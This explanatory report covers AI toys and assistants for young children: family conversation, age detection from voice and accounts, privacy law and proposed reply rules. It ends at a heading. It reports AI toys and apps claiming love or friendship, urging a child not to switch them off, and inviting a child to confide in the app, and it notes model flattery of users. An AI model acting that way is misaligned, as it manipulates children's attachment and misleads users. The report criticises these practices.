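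In *Value Added*, Stuckelman, Strouse and Troseth (2021) ran a randomised trial to test whether the benefit lasts after the character has gone. They asked families with 3- and 4-year-olds to read the e-book ten times over two weeks. Some families had the version with the character, some had the plain version and some could choose each time. Afterwards, all the families read a different e-book and an ordinary picture book on camera. Observers rated the families who had always had the character as warmer and more responsive to each other than those who had never had it. The analysis included 73 children, most from well-off families, so it doesn't establish that the benefit also lasts in the lower-income families the design was meant to help.

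The gain does not seem to depend on removing the screen either. *Page and screen* (Strouse, Troseth and Stuckelman, 2023) found no evidence that a digital format or automatic narration reduced talk compared with the printed book. Games and buttons are more of a problem, because parent and child may argue over who gets to use them.

Rowe, Turco and Blatt (2021) studied whether phones, the device that usually distracts parents, could get families talking. They gave 76 lower-income families with 3- and 4-year-olds three apps meant to start conversations, and recorded the families using them on the first day and three weeks later. The apps prompted rich conversation, but the researchers compared families with themselves over time, so the study can't show how much the same families would have talked without an app.

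### AI that helps the parent

Language models could extend this approach by suggesting questions about whatever the family is reading or doing. Some reading agents already try to serve both parent and child. *Learning Together* (2025) describes StoryBuddy, which can suggest questions while a parent and child read together. If the parent is unavailable, it can lead the session and let the parent review it later. These two modes could have opposite effects on family talk, so a trial of shared reading alone wouldn't justify advertising the mode in which StoryBuddy leads.

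Other systems speak only to the adult. *PACEE* (2025) tested one that helps parents talk about feelings with children aged 3 to 6. Its designers chose to support parents because children this young feel emotions strongly but can't say much about them, and rely on a parent to calm down. In a study of 16 parent-child pairs, the system led to deeper conversations about emotions than a simpler language-model assistant did. Both groups used AI, so the study doesn't show whether either did better than parents without it.

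*PAPEL* (2026) is about parents who teach preschoolers English through play. In an early test, a hidden person played the part of the AI and answered only when a parent pressed a button. Parents liked the suggestions for vocabulary and for the next step in a game. This feedback is useful for designers, but it doesn't show that the suggestions led parents and children to talk more.

These systems have a practical advantage because the parent, rather than the software, has to understand a three-year-old's speech. But a parent who is out, asleep or cooking dinner can't use them.

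### No recordings yet of life with an AI toy

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared how much families talk when they have an AI toy at home and when they don't. The University of Cambridge study of Gabbo didn't observe families at home. Goodacre worries that children may tell a toy about their feelings instead of telling a grown-up. That would be an especially important kind of displacement, but 14 filmed sessions can't show whether it happens.

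In the eight-day home study of the ELLA storytelling robot, children used the robot for only about 1.4 hours each. It told at most four stories a day and a session lasted about six minutes, so it could take up little more than 20 minutes a day. This suggests that the limit does more to keep the robot from displacing talk with adults than anything it might say about the importance of family.

Antony and colleagues also describe conversations that the robot prompted. One four-year-old asked his father more questions about giraffes after a giraffe story. Another used two of the robot's words, "perseverance" and "gumption", while reading with a parent about a girl who kept trying to ride a bike. During sessions, a father repeated the robot's questions for his son, and an older sibling whispered answers. These are parents' anecdotes and selected clips, so they don't show whether the families talked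 more overall.

The Cambridge researchers advise parents to play with the child and toy together and to keep the toy in a shared room. Weak speech recognition could discourage this. Gabbo and ELLA both worked poorly with several voices, and if a toy works best when nobody else is talking, families have a reason to leave the child alone with it.

A study of AI toys would also need to separate a child's turns with the toy from her turns with people, which Brushe's team didn't have to do. A child who talks to a toy rabbit all afternoon vocalises more, even if she says less to her parents, and the software might mistake the rabbit's synthetic voice for an adult's. Researchers who counted all turns together could therefore report more conversation between child and adults when there was less.

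### Children who hear little talk

The best argument for a talking machine is that some children have few people to talk to. A parent may work two jobs, be ill or be caring for a newborn. Parents with depression tend to respond to their infants less often and less predictably, according to research that Reed reviews. If the realistic alternative is an hour of television or an hour alone, a toy that answers would displace little conversation. Antony and colleagues make a version of this case for ELLA, which they designed partly for families with limited access to good language support.

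Supporters of this argument often cite a "30 million word gap" by age 3 between children from poorer and richer families, a 1995 estimate whose methods critics have challenged. Troseth and colleagues point to later research that also found gaps, but income is a poor guide to how much any one family talks to its children. In day-long recordings of low-income Spanish-speaking families, some parents spoke to their children 18 times as much as others did. A company or charity that gave toys to every poor family would reach many children who already have plenty of conversation.

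Children with few people to talk to may also be the hardest for the toy to help, because they would get less of the adult support that children had in the robot studies. A child can also use the toy at times when somebody would otherwise have talked to her, as well as when nobody would have.

The obvious alternative is to help the adults, which has at least some support from randomised trials. Coaching parents has raised children's early vocabulary, at least for a while. *Fostering Infant/Toddler Mental Health and Language in Underserved Family Child Care Settings* describes a trial of training for people who look after infants and toddlers in home-based childcare. Children whose caregivers had the training vocalised more and heard less background media than those whose caregivers were still waiting for it. The adults didn't say more words. Conversational turns seemed to increase by a fairly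 large amount, but the result wasn't statistically significant.

To justify a toy for these children, researchers would need to recruit families whose recordings show little talk and randomly assign them to receive the toy, caregiver coaching at a similar cost, or neither. They would record whole days before the trial and again months later, once the novelty had worn off. They would also test the children on words the toy hadn't taught.

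Such a trial would have to be large. In the Australian recordings, three-year-olds' daily turns had a standard deviation of 404, and the researchers estimated a loss of 68 turns for an hour of screen time. By the usual rule of thumb, each group would need 16 × (404/68)², or about 565, families. Recording several days per family and adjusting for how much each family talked at the start would reduce that number considerably. But a study of ten or twenty families couldn't detect a loss of this size, so finding no drop in family talk would be little reassurance.

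## Detecting that a young child is speaking

A system has to detect that a three-year-old is talking before it can wait longer for her or answer her more simply. A toymaker can assume the user is a young child, but the maker of a phone assistant or kitchen speaker can't. The usual solution is to look up the age on the account, which rarely works for children this young because they have no account and talk to a phone or speaker that a parent set up.

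### Whose age?

A household device may need to take account of several people's ages at once.

| Situation | Account holder | Speaker | Who else can hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| A father alone in the kitchen asks his phone for a recipe | Adult | Adult | Nobody |
| A toddler talks to her father's phone on the sofa | Adult | Toddler | Perhaps nobody |
| A mother asks a speaker for the news at breakfast | Adult | Adult | A preschooler |

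The account looks the same in all three cases. Software that analyses voices could tell the toddler on the sofa from her father, but it couldn't detect the preschooler at breakfast unless he spoke.

A child who is speaking also calls for a different response from a child who is only listening. If a toddler is speaking, the whole conversation should suit her. If a preschooler is listening while his mother asks a question, she still wants an adult answer, perhaps with violent details left out. A baby who babbles while her father dictates a message may set off a detector, but the phone shouldn't start talking to her.

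### Six kinds of evidence

Age assurance means any method of establishing or estimating a user's age. In 2025 Australia tested more than 60 such technologies as it prepared to bar under-16s from social media. The government's announcement, *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*, distinguishes verification, which relies on documents, from estimation, which uses physical features, and inference, which uses information a company already has. Verification doesn't help when a child borrows a parent's phone, because the documents would be the parent's. The remaining methods use six kinds of evidence.

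| Evidence | Input | Output | Typical failure with a young child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared age | Birth date typed at sign-up | Account holder's age | The child never signed up |
| Operating-system bracket | Age an adult enters for the device's main user | One of four age ranges | The child borrows an adult's device |
| Account behaviour | Topics, hours of use, age of the account | Whether the user seems to be under 18 | A parent's habits outweigh a few minutes of the child's |
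| Voice | A few seconds of sound | Estimated age, or yes or no | The clip is too short or noisy |
| Face | Camera image | Estimated age, or yes or no | The device has no camera, or the child is out of view |
| Wording and topic | Transcript | Estimated age, or yes or no | The transcript is wrong or too short |

None of these methods appears to have a published accuracy figure for children under six talking to a consumer product.

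### Declared ages and California's age brackets

The age declared on an account can be correct but unhelpful, because it describes the person who signed up, who may not be the person speaking. An assistant could ask "How old are you?", and many three-year-olds would answer, but some would only hold up three fingers, which an assistant that relies on audio would miss. A parent can also create a profile for a child, which works well if someone switches to it before the child starts talking.

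California's Digital Age Assurance Act will require an adult who sets up a phone, tablet or computer to enter the age of its main user. The operating system then sends an age bracket to apps. The original act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1043* (2025), takes effect on 1 January 2027. For devices set up before that date, operating system companies have until 1 July 2027 to let adults enter an age.

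The age brackets are under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 or over, so a two-year-old asking for a song gets the same label as a twelve-year-old writing an essay. An early draft of the bill, available on the bill-tracking site LegiPlex, had separate brackets for children under 5 and children aged 5 to 9. The state senate later changed the brackets to match California's consumer privacy law, according to the California Assembly's *AB 1043* (2025). The four brackets in the final act are a minimum, so a company might be able to send narrower ones. But the act also requires companies to send no more information than they need to comply, which could discourage them from trying.

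The signal describes the device's main user. Apps will at least receive "under 13" if a four-year-old has her own tablet and her parents enter her age, but they will receive "18 or over" if she borrows her mother's phone. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1856* (2026) says that amendments to the act partly responded to streaming services' concerns about family accounts. The amended text in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) imposes no liability when someone other than the main user is using a shared device.

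The act also excludes the use of physical products but covers apps on general-purpose devices. It therefore probably doesn't cover a talking plush rabbit, though it may cover the phone app a parent uses to set up the rabbit.

Under the act, a developer that has "clear and convincing information" that the signal is wrong must use that information instead, which could help younger children. The act's examples include an age that a parent gives for a child's subaccount. The act doesn't specify whether an estimate from the child's voice could meet that standard.

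### Guessing from how an account behaves

In January 2026, OpenAI began predicting whether accounts on ChatGPT's consumer plans belong to someone under 18. Its model uses the user's stated age, the account's age, the times of day the user is usually active and changes in use over time, according to *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). A later help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a person discusses. Neither page gives an error rate. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that the system has mistaken some adults for teenagers.

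This method can work for a fifteen-year-old with her own account, because months of homework questions leave a pattern. But a preschooler on his father's phone adds only ten minutes of dinosaur questions to three years of work emails and tax advice. Even if the system detected him, it would move the account to ChatGPT for Teens. Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026) says that version is for ages 13 to 17. Its restrictions on violent and sexual content are useful, but it wasn't designed for a child who can't read.

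Adults mistakenly placed in the teen version can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. OpenAI then stops running age prediction on that account. This is sensible if only one person uses the account, but after a father proves his age, the system no longer checks for signs that his son is using the phone.

### What a voice gives away

A voice is better evidence because it comes from the person speaking. Young children have shorter vocal tracts than adults, which makes their voices sound different, and their pronunciation is less consistent. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people judged the ages of 5- to 18-year-olds from single syllables and were wrong by about 1.8 years on average.

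Stewart and colleagues tested whether language models that take in sound directly can do the same. They played each model recordings of 28 children aged 5 to 10 and 250 schoolchildren aged roughly 8 to 11, and asked whether the speaker was over 13. The table gives the share of wrong answers, excluding refusals and errors.

| Recordings | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o Audio Preview | Nemotron 3 Nano Omni |
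|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 5–10, scripted, about 6 seconds | 3.6% | No usable result | 23.8% |
| Ages 5–10, spontaneous, about 6 seconds | 9.5% | No usable result | 39.5% |
| Ages 8–11, spontaneous, about 30 seconds | 11.6% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| Ages 8–11, spontaneous, about 6 seconds | 15.5% | 42.5% | 29.7% |

All three models did worse on the shorter clips of the older children, which is a bad sign for detecting toddlers, since many of their remarks last only a second or two. Asked for an exact age on the scripted clips, Gemini was wrong by 1.5 years on average. Guessing "seven" for every child would have been wrong by only 1.1 years. Gemini's estimates did rise with the children's real ages, so the sound contained some usable information about age.

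Some of the worst errors came from a faulty software library, which garbled the recordings in an early round of tests before they reached Gemini. The model still gave confident answers for most clips, and estimated an average age of 36.8 for children who were 7.4 on average. It estimated one 7-year-old's age as 48, then as 7 after the researchers updated the library. The fault produced no error message, so a product with the same fault could treat young children as adults for months before anyone noticed.

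These results leave it unclear how well voice detection would work for children under six. The study included no child younger than five, and newer models may do better. A three-year-old may also be easier to detect than a ten-year-old because she sounds less like an adult. Because the study included no adults, it measured how often a model misses a child but not how often it mistakes an adult for one.

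Purpose-built classifiers score better. Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained one to identify a child's exact age in years (*Layer-Wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Representations for Age and Gender Classification*). It was right for 86% of recordings of British children aged 4 to 14 and 97% of recordings of American children aged 6 to 11. But the American set had only 76 children, and the researchers seem to have split it into training and test sets by recording instead of by child, so the classifier may have partly recognised voices from its training data. This study didn't include adults either.

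The closest evidence from real homes comes from software for language research. In *BabyHuBERT*, Charlot, Kunze and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 13,000 hours of recordings from devices that children wore during the day. Its task is to determine whether the speaker is the child wearing the recorder, another child, a man or a woman. It receives an F1 score for each type of speaker, which is 100 if it finds all of that speaker's speech and never attributes anyone else's speech to them.

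| Speaker | BabyHuBERT | Second human listener |
|---|---|---|
| Child wearing the recorder | 67.1 | 79.7 |
| Other children | 56.1 | 60.4 |
| Men | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| Women | 75.5 | 71.5 |

The model recognised adults' voices about as well as a person did, but it was clearly worse than a person at recognising the voice of the child wearing the recorder. A smart speaker across the room would have a harder task because its microphone isn't on the child's chest. In some of its errors, the model probably mistook one child for another, which wouldn't matter for a product that only needs to tell children from adults. The model's licence forbids commercial use and surveillance, so companies can't simply adopt it.

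A useful test would use thousands of short remarks by children under six and by adults, recorded from across a room, and report how often the system misses a child and how often it mistakes an adult for one. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

### Faces and words

Software can also estimate age from a camera image. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part D* found that age estimation suits yes-or-no decisions, such as whether somebody is old enough for a service. *Trial reveals flaws in tech intended to enforce Australian social media ban*, a news article from before the trial ended, archived by News Sniffer, reports that face scans estimated age to within 18 months 85% of the time. Some of the software mistook teenagers for people in their 20s or 30s.

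These tests concerned teenagers near a legal age limit. Telling a two-year-old's face from her mother's should be much easier, but a company would still need to test it. The more basic problem is that many speakers and toys have no camera, and a phone lying on a rug mostly captures the ceiling. If a mother holds the phone while her son talks to it, the video may show only her face.

A child's words alone are weaker evidence of age than a recording of the child's speech. Stewart and colleagues also gave the models written transcripts of the 8- to 11-year-olds' 30-second clips. Gemini and GPT-4o each estimated that the speaker was over 13 in more than half of their answers, compared with 11.6% and 2.5%, respectively, from the audio. With transcripts of six-second clips, Gemini's average age estimate rose from 11.3 to 16.2 years.

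A toddler's "Want bus" is a stronger clue to age than a ten-year-old's sentence about magnets. But the speech recogniser may turn it into something an adult would say, and the transcript leaves out the sound of the child's voice. Topic can also mislead, because parents ask about dinosaurs and request lullabies. An adult who is learning English may speak in two-word sentences, so a system that judged age by grammar alone would talk down to that adult.

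### Why most alarms would be false

If young children rarely use the accounts a detector monitors, most of its flags would be wrong even if it were accurate. Suppose a company checks one million voice sessions on adult accounts, and a young child is speaking in 1% of them. Its detector catches 95% of those sessions and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. It would then flag 9,500 sessions correctly and 29,700 wrongly, so about three in four flags would be wrong. These figures are invented, and a real detector would probably do worse.

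| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young child speaking | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| No young child speaking | 29,700 | 960,300 | 990,000 |
| Total | 39,200 | 960,800 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,500 of the 39,200 flags, or about 24%, are correct. Adult sessions outnumber child sessions 99 to 1, so even a 3% false alarm rate produces about three times as many false flags as correct ones. To make 90% of its flags correct while still catching 95% of the children, the company would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 0.1%.

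The same detector's flags would be right more often on a family tablet. If a young child were speaking in 10% of sessions, 78% of the flags would be right, and at 30% of sessions, 93% would be. A company therefore can't say how reliable its flags are without stating who uses the device.

It also matters whether the 3% applies to a session or to a single remark. If the detector checked 20 remarks in a session and had an independent 3% chance of error on each, it would wrongly flag about 46% of adult sessions at least once. Repeated checks can also give a detector more chances to miss a child. Stewart and colleagues asked Gemini the same question 27 times about each of 28 children, with different background noise. Gemini got only 6.1% of the answers wrong, but it judged 68% of the children to be over 13 at least once. If a product let users keep retrying an age check, many children would eventually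 pass.

### Small changes on weak evidence

When the detector flags a child, the chance that a young child is speaking rises from 1% to 24%, which means about three false alarms for every correct flag. A company should therefore respond to a flag with small changes and save disruptive ones, such as locking the account, for strong evidence.

Suppose *p* is the probability that a flag is right. Responding to the flag is worthwhile if *p* times the benefit to a child is greater than (1 − *p*) times the harm to an adult. If *p* is 24%, the benefit has to be a little more than three times the harm.

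Shorter sentences and a gentler voice pass that test easily, because a child can follow the reply and an adult may not notice the change. The system could also leave out frightening details unless the speaker asks for them. Ending the conversation or insisting on speaking to an adult fails the test in most cases, because three people would lose their recipe or directions for each child it protected.

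The right threshold also depends on the request. If a childlike voice asks how to open the pills in the bathroom, a 24% chance that the speaker is a young child is more than enough reason to ask them to fetch a grown-up. The request delays an adult by a few seconds and could save a child's life.

Further evidence can justify stronger responses. If the company required flags from two independent, equally accurate checks, 9,025 child sessions and 891 others would meet that requirement. About 91% of the sessions flagged twice would be child sessions, but the company would miss 975 child sessions instead of 500. Real checks are rarely independent, since a woman whose high voice misleads the detector once will probably mislead it again. A second check would help more if it used different evidence, such as wording or a child's profile on the account.

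Stewart and colleagues similarly counted a speaker as over 13 only if the model both classified the speaker that way and separately estimated an age of 13 or more. This cut errors to below 3% in ten of the twelve combinations of model and recordings they compared. The rule worked because answers to the two questions tended to be wrong on different recordings. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part F* also reports that multi-step checks can reduce error rates.

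California's revised design code includes a version of this principle. According to Orrick's *Age Appropriate Design Code Act*, the code takes effect in January 2027 and asks businesses to estimate age with a "reasonable level of certainty appropriate to the risks". The wording is about services that under-18s are likely to access, and the same reasoning applies to a toddler.

A graded response should also be easy to undo. If the toddler hands the phone back and her father asks about his mortgage, the system should return to adult speech without making him prove his age.

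### Treating everyone as a child

A company could instead skip detection and treat every user as a child until shown otherwise. California's new law covers companion chatbots, which are human-like and can sustain a relationship. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator can either determine age through the state's age signal or apply the law's child protections to everyone.

Treating every user as a child is clearly right for an AI toy, because nearly all its users are children and an adult loses little when the toy talks simply. It also suits some features of a general assistant, which shouldn't read graphic violence aloud unless someone has asked for it.

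Restricting all phone sessions by default would protect all 10,000 children in the invented example, including the 500 the detector misses, but it would also restrict 990,000 adult sessions. Many adults would prove their age to remove the restrictions. If that proof then applied to the account permanently, as OpenAI's does, a child who borrowed the phone would get the adult version. The default restrictions would protect that child only if the adult setting expired or applied to a single request.

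The company also has to decide what to do when the detector gives no answer. On the six-second clips, GPT-4o often refused to answer or returned an error. When it did answer, it was wrong 42.5% of the time. Counting every missing answer as "child" lowered the error rate to 14.7%, while counting them all as "adult" raised it to 80.1%. If the system makes only mild changes for children, such as using simpler speech, "child" is the better default. A company that advertises an error rate should say how it counted missing answers.

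### The privacy cost of listening

A system that detects young children by voice has to process the child's voice and the voices of everyone else nearby. California's bracket signal avoids this, which is one reason the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children* calls it "privacy protective". But the signal can't detect a toddler on a borrowed phone, so protecting her better means giving up some of her privacy.

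In the United States, the main limits come from a federal rule under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). The rule covers online services directed at children under 13, and other services whose operators actually know they are collecting personal information from a child under 13. It counts a recording of a child's voice as personal information, so a company generally needs a parent's verifiable consent before collecting one. This means making a reasonable effort to check that the person consenting is the parent.

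The Federal Trade Commission amended its children's privacy rule in 2025, and companies had to comply with most of the changes by April 2026. The rule's definition of personal information now includes voiceprints that software can use to recognise a person. A detector that only estimates age may not need a voiceprint, but a smart speaker that learns to recognise the family's three-year-old does. Companies must get separate parental consent to disclose a child's information to third parties, unless the service can't work without the disclosure.

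The amended rule has an exception for voice requests. A company can collect a recording of a child without consent if it uses the recording only to respond to the request, deletes it immediately afterwards, and collects no other personal information at the same time. This could cover a toddler who asks for a song, but it wouldn't allow a toy company to keep her recordings to improve its speech recognition.

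Estimating her age is a different purpose from playing her song, so the exception doesn't clearly cover it. In a policy statement in February 2026, the commission said it would not enforce the consent requirement against general-audience services that collect personal information solely to determine a user's age. The conditions include using the information for nothing else and deleting it promptly. This makes voice detection less risky for companies, but the commission could reverse its enforcement policy more easily than it could change the rule.

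The rule also gives companies a reason not to check for children. A company that never checks can more easily say it didn't know its general assistant was recording a child. If the company runs a detector, a reliable flag might count as actual knowledge and trigger the consent requirement. It is much less clear whether a flag that is right 24% of the time would count.

Even careful researchers can lose track of where children's recordings are kept. To test Nemotron, Stewart and colleagues had to upload children's speech to an outside platform, and learned only later that it kept the files by default. They had those files deleted, then deleted their own copies of the schoolchildren's recordings at the request of the organisation that had supplied them. A company handling millions of sessions could make the same mistake with far more recordings.

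### Keeping the sound on the device

The best way to reduce this privacy risk is to run the detector on the phone or smart speaker itself. A small model would analyse a few seconds of sound, produce a single result such as "probably a young child", and discard the sound. Only that result would go to the language model, so the company would have no recording to leak, sell or use for training.

*Knowledge Transfer for Efficient On-device False Trigger Mitigation* (Dighe, Marchi and colleagues, 2020) describes small Apple models that judge from sound alone, without transcribing the words, whether somebody is talking to a voice assistant. The models rejected 87% of accidental activations while accepting 99% of real requests. A version that processed sound as it arrived took an average of 1.69 seconds to reject an accidental activation. Detecting age is a different problem, so these figures don't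 predict how well an age detector would work, but they show that a small device can make this kind of judgement quickly.

On-device detection protects a child's privacy less if the product sends the child's voice to a server anyway, as most AI toys do. *Adapting Whisper for Lightweight and Efficient Automatic Speech Recognition of Children* (2025) is one attempt to move speech recognition onto the device. Until that works well for preschoolers, a phone or speaker could check the speaker's age before sending anything, and hold back the recording if the voice seems to be a young child's and no parent has agreed to share it. The device would then need a simple stored reply, because a three-year-old won't understand why it has gone quiet.

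## How an AI system should behave with a young child

Detecting a three-year-old's voice is only useful if the system then behaves differently. Shorter sentences are an easy change, but developers also have to decide whether the system should remember her, call itself her friend, or keep the conversation going when she starts to lose interest. No experiment seems to have tested a whole set of such rules with young children, so developers have to derive them from studies of people, video, robots and a few products that use language models.

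### Twelve rules and their support

In the table, "direct" support means that researchers observed young children using conversational AI. Support "by analogy" comes from studies of people, video or simpler machines. For a "precaution", no study shows that the rule helps, but the drawbacks of following it are small compared with the harm it might prevent.

| Finding | Rule | Support | What would change the rule |
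|---|---|---|---|
| Preschoolers often pause for a second in mid-speech, and children aged 4 to 6 lost interest in a robot that took 10 seconds to answer | Say one short thing, then wait about two seconds for the child to finish | Direct for the timing, by analogy for short turns | Software that reliably predicts when a preschooler has finished |
| Toddlers learned names better when an adult followed their attention | Talk about what the child brought up, and join in pretend games | By analogy | A trial in which preschoolers learn more when the system picks the topic |
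| Toddlers have trouble applying what they learn on a screen to real objects | Point the child to real things and people ("Can you find a spoon?") | By analogy | Evidence that children use the system's words in daily life without such prompts |
| Parents of 3- to 5-year-olds talked over three times as much when an e-book character gave them questions to ask | Invite a nearby adult to answer or join in | By analogy | Home recordings in which these invitations don't increase family talk |
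| Three-year-olds tend to call a robot alive whatever it does | Say "I'm a computer" whenever the child asks | Precaution | Tests could improve the wording, but honesty doesn't need a measured benefit |
| Children aged 4 to 9 shared more with a robot that seemed to have feelings | Never claim to love or miss the child, or to be a friend | By analogy | Evidence that such claims don't affect whom children confide in |
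| Many children aged 3 to 6 said they would tell a robot a secret | Never ask for or promise secrecy | Precaution | Evidence could change how a company informs adults, but not this rule |
| A limit of four short stories kept one robot's use to about 20 minutes a day | Don't use streaks, rewards for returning or pleas to stay | Precaution | A long trial in which reminders raise vocabulary without reducing family talk |
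| A four-year-old thought a robot that had misheard him didn't want to talk to him | Stop as soon as the child wants to, and make clear that the ending isn't the child's fault | Direct, but from one child | Tests in which another kind of ending upsets children less |
| Children aged 6 to 9 wanted to befriend a robot that could think, remember, choose and talk | Remember only what the activity needs, for a limited time | Precaution | A trial in which personal memory improves learning without more confiding |
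| A toy misheard a sad three-year-old and changed the subject | If a child may be in danger or distress, stop the activity and send the child to an adult at once | Direct for the failure, precaution for the remedy | Evidence that another response gets help to children faster |
| Preschoolers tend to believe a confident speaker when they have nothing else to go on | Say "I'm not sure" when that is true, and suggest asking an adult | By analogy | Evidence that preschoolers ignore or misunderstand these words |

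These rules are mainly for preschoolers. Speech systems can barely recognize what toddlers say, so the best response to a toddler is usually one simple sentence and a request to fetch a grown-up. A system shouldn't start conversations with infants, because nobody has shown that infants learn from such conversations.

The two-second wait is a judgement call, slightly longer than the 1.5 seconds that proved too short for some children using ELLA. After asking a question, a system could wait longer, perhaps five seconds, before repeating it in simpler words. A small light could show that the system is still listening.

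Companies have a financial reason to break the rule against pulling a child back to the AI. In Brookings' *Raising Young Children in an AI World* (2026), Hirsh-Pasek describes AI that tells a child how much it loves her, that it missed her and that she shouldn't turn it off. Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* notes that some companies market their toys as always-available companions but limit free use to 30 hours a month. Once a child is fond of such a toy, her parents face pressure to pay. Yet only 22% of parents in the organisation's poll wanted AI toys to be companions, and 56% said they didn't, so a toy that never says "I missed you" would disappoint few buyers.

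### Handing over to an adult

The handover rule is the hardest to carry out, because a phone can't fetch anyone and the nearest adult may be the one harming the child. In Brookings' *AI in the Nursery* (2026), the paediatrician Tiffany Munzer, lead author of the American Academy of Pediatrics' 2026 policy on digital media, shows how one AI app responded when researchers told it, "My mom is hitting me." The app suggested talking to the child's father or another trusted grown-up, then added, "You can always talk to me, too. I'm here for you."

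Munzer objects to that ending because an app isn't there for a child in the way a caregiver is. The first part of the reply sensibly directed the child to an adult other than the one doing the hitting. The reply should have stopped there, because a young child might hear the last two sentences as a reason to stay with the phone.

An automatic alert to the account holder could make matters worse if the account belongs to the mother. The words might also come from a speech recognition error or a game with dolls, so someone trained in child protection should check before a company contacts anyone outside the family. That takes time and staff, and a stranger may listen to a recording from a family's home. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* says the company will report cases to the authorities if a minor may be at imminent risk of sexual abuse or exploitation, but that commitment doesn't mention a child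 who is being hit.

For everyday distress, such as a nightmare or a scraped knee, the system's response can be much simpler. It can say "Go and find your grown-up" and, if the child keeps talking, repeat it more loudly so someone in the next room might hear.

### Where the rules conflict

Warmth helps hold a child's attention. Preschoolers concentrated better on a story when a robot read it expressively. But if a toy warmly says "I love playing with you", a child may think it cares about her. A designer can keep most of the benefit by having the toy respond warmly to what the child is doing. For example, "You made it really tall!" is friendly without claiming that the toy feels anything.

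An AI system should praise a child for something the child did, not for every remark. Hirsh-Pasek says AI praises children far more than their parents do, but she gives no source.

Tests on adult conversations suggest that developers can adjust how agreeable a model is, but with a trade-off. Anthropic had three of its late-2025 models continue old conversations in which earlier models may have flattered the user. The model trained to push back most corrected course appropriately 37% of the time, compared with 10% for one trained to push back less. But Anthropic found that the first model's pushback could feel excessive. A developer would have to find the right balance for preschoolers by watching them use the system, because children that young can't give written feedback.

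Memory creates a similar problem. A toy that remembers a boy's interest in diggers can choose better stories for him, and one that remembers he says "bah" for "bus" will understand him better. But Common Sense Media lists remembering earlier conversations and frequently using a child's name among the features companies use to build attachment.

What the toy remembers matters more than whether it has a memory. A list of words a boy is practising helps with the lesson, while a record of his quarrels with his sister mostly makes the toy seem to know him. A maker could keep lesson records for a month, never store personal ones, and let parents see and delete everything. The toy could then say "Let's do diggers again" but not "You were sad on Tuesday. Are you feeling better?" That question would be kind from an aunt, but from a toy it invites a child to bring his troubles back to it. Parents can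 also supply the information themselves, as they did with ELLA when they chose the words it taught.

Refusing to talk to a young child on an adult's account is cautious, but it could leave a frightened child alone. Suppose a four-year-old wakes at night, finds his mother's phone and says, "There's a monster." A message about age limits would be useless to him. A long, soothing chat would calm him but could keep him from waking his mother. The best compromise is a two-sentence reply, such as "That sounds scary. Go and wake up your grown-up." If he comes back and says he can't wake her, the system should treat this as a possible emergency and help him call for help, whatever its usual rule about children his age. When Common Sense Media's testers told toys they were hurt, scared or in danger, some toys suggested going to a trusted adult, some treated it as a game, and some refused to engage.

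Honesty can also conflict with pretend play. Gabbo's statement that it did not sleep was true, but it spoiled the game. When a child has started a game, a plush rabbit can pretend to be sleepy or hungry, just as an uncle can pretend to be a dragon. If the child then seriously asks, "Are you really hungry?", the rabbit should say that it was pretending and that toys don't eat. Even in a game, the rabbit should leave out some feelings. If it says it is lonely whenever the child goes away, it gives her a reason to stay, even if it is only pretending.

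The ban on secrets means that the toy never says "I won't tell", because the child may go on to say something the company has to act on. It doesn't mean that parents should get a transcript of everything. If a child says, "Don't tell Mummy," a suitable answer is "I don't keep secrets. You can tell a grown-up you trust." That lets the child choose someone else if she is afraid of her mother.

### "Are you my friend?"

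Suppose a three-year-old picks up her father's phone while he is cooking and asks its general-purpose assistant, "Are you my friend?" The account is her father's, so the system's only evidence that a child is speaking is a high voice and four short words.

A poor reply would be: "Of course! You're my best friend, and I love talking to you! You can tell me anything. What did you do today?" Rethinking Schools' *AI Under 6* quotes Gabbo saying something similar: "We're the best of friends. Want to tell me about your day?" The reply is contingent, so it would do well on any simple measure of responsiveness, but the friendship and the love are false. "You can tell me anything" invites her to confide in a phone. The question about her day is also a problem, because it starts a conversation she might otherwise have with her father over dinner.

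An assistant can also fail by giving a young child an honest answer she won't understand, such as "I am an AI language model and cannot form friendships. Users must be at least 13." She may conclude only that she did something wrong.

A better reply would be: "What a kind question! I'm a computer. I can talk, but I can't be a friend like a person can. Who do you play with? Go and tell your grown-up!"

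The assistant starts warmly, without saying that it enjoyed her question. It says "computer" because she may know that word, unlike "language model". Some preschoolers think computers have feelings, so the assistant also explains what being a computer means for her question. It mentions talking because children often take the ability to hold a conversation as a sign of a mind.

When a young child asks the assistant a question, it might reply "Who do you play with?" and suggest that she tell her grown-up. This stays on her subject while directing her towards real people, and she can answer with one name. If she tells her father, he can respond, "Oh, Maya from nursery!" The assistant says "your grown-up" because it doesn't know which adult is nearby. It doesn't ask her to come back soon, and it should store nothing about her. If the speaker were actually an adult with a high voice, the reply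 would sound childish but do no harm.

A young child may not go to her grown-up when the assistant suggests it. If she says, "I want you to be my friend," the assistant can say, "That's nice of you. I'm still a computer. Let's find your grown-up." If she asks whether the assistant is sad, it can say, "No. Computers don't get sad." But if she says that nobody plays with her, the assistant should say that this sounds hard and that her grown-up will want to know, rather than respond with a cheerful line about computers.

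Nobody has tested this wording. The reply Gibson suggested to Dezeen offers a hug, which suits a plush rabbit better than a phone. Researchers could compare several replies, record how many children go to an adult after each one, and later ask the children whether the phone can feel sad or keep a secret.

### What developers and expert bodies ask for

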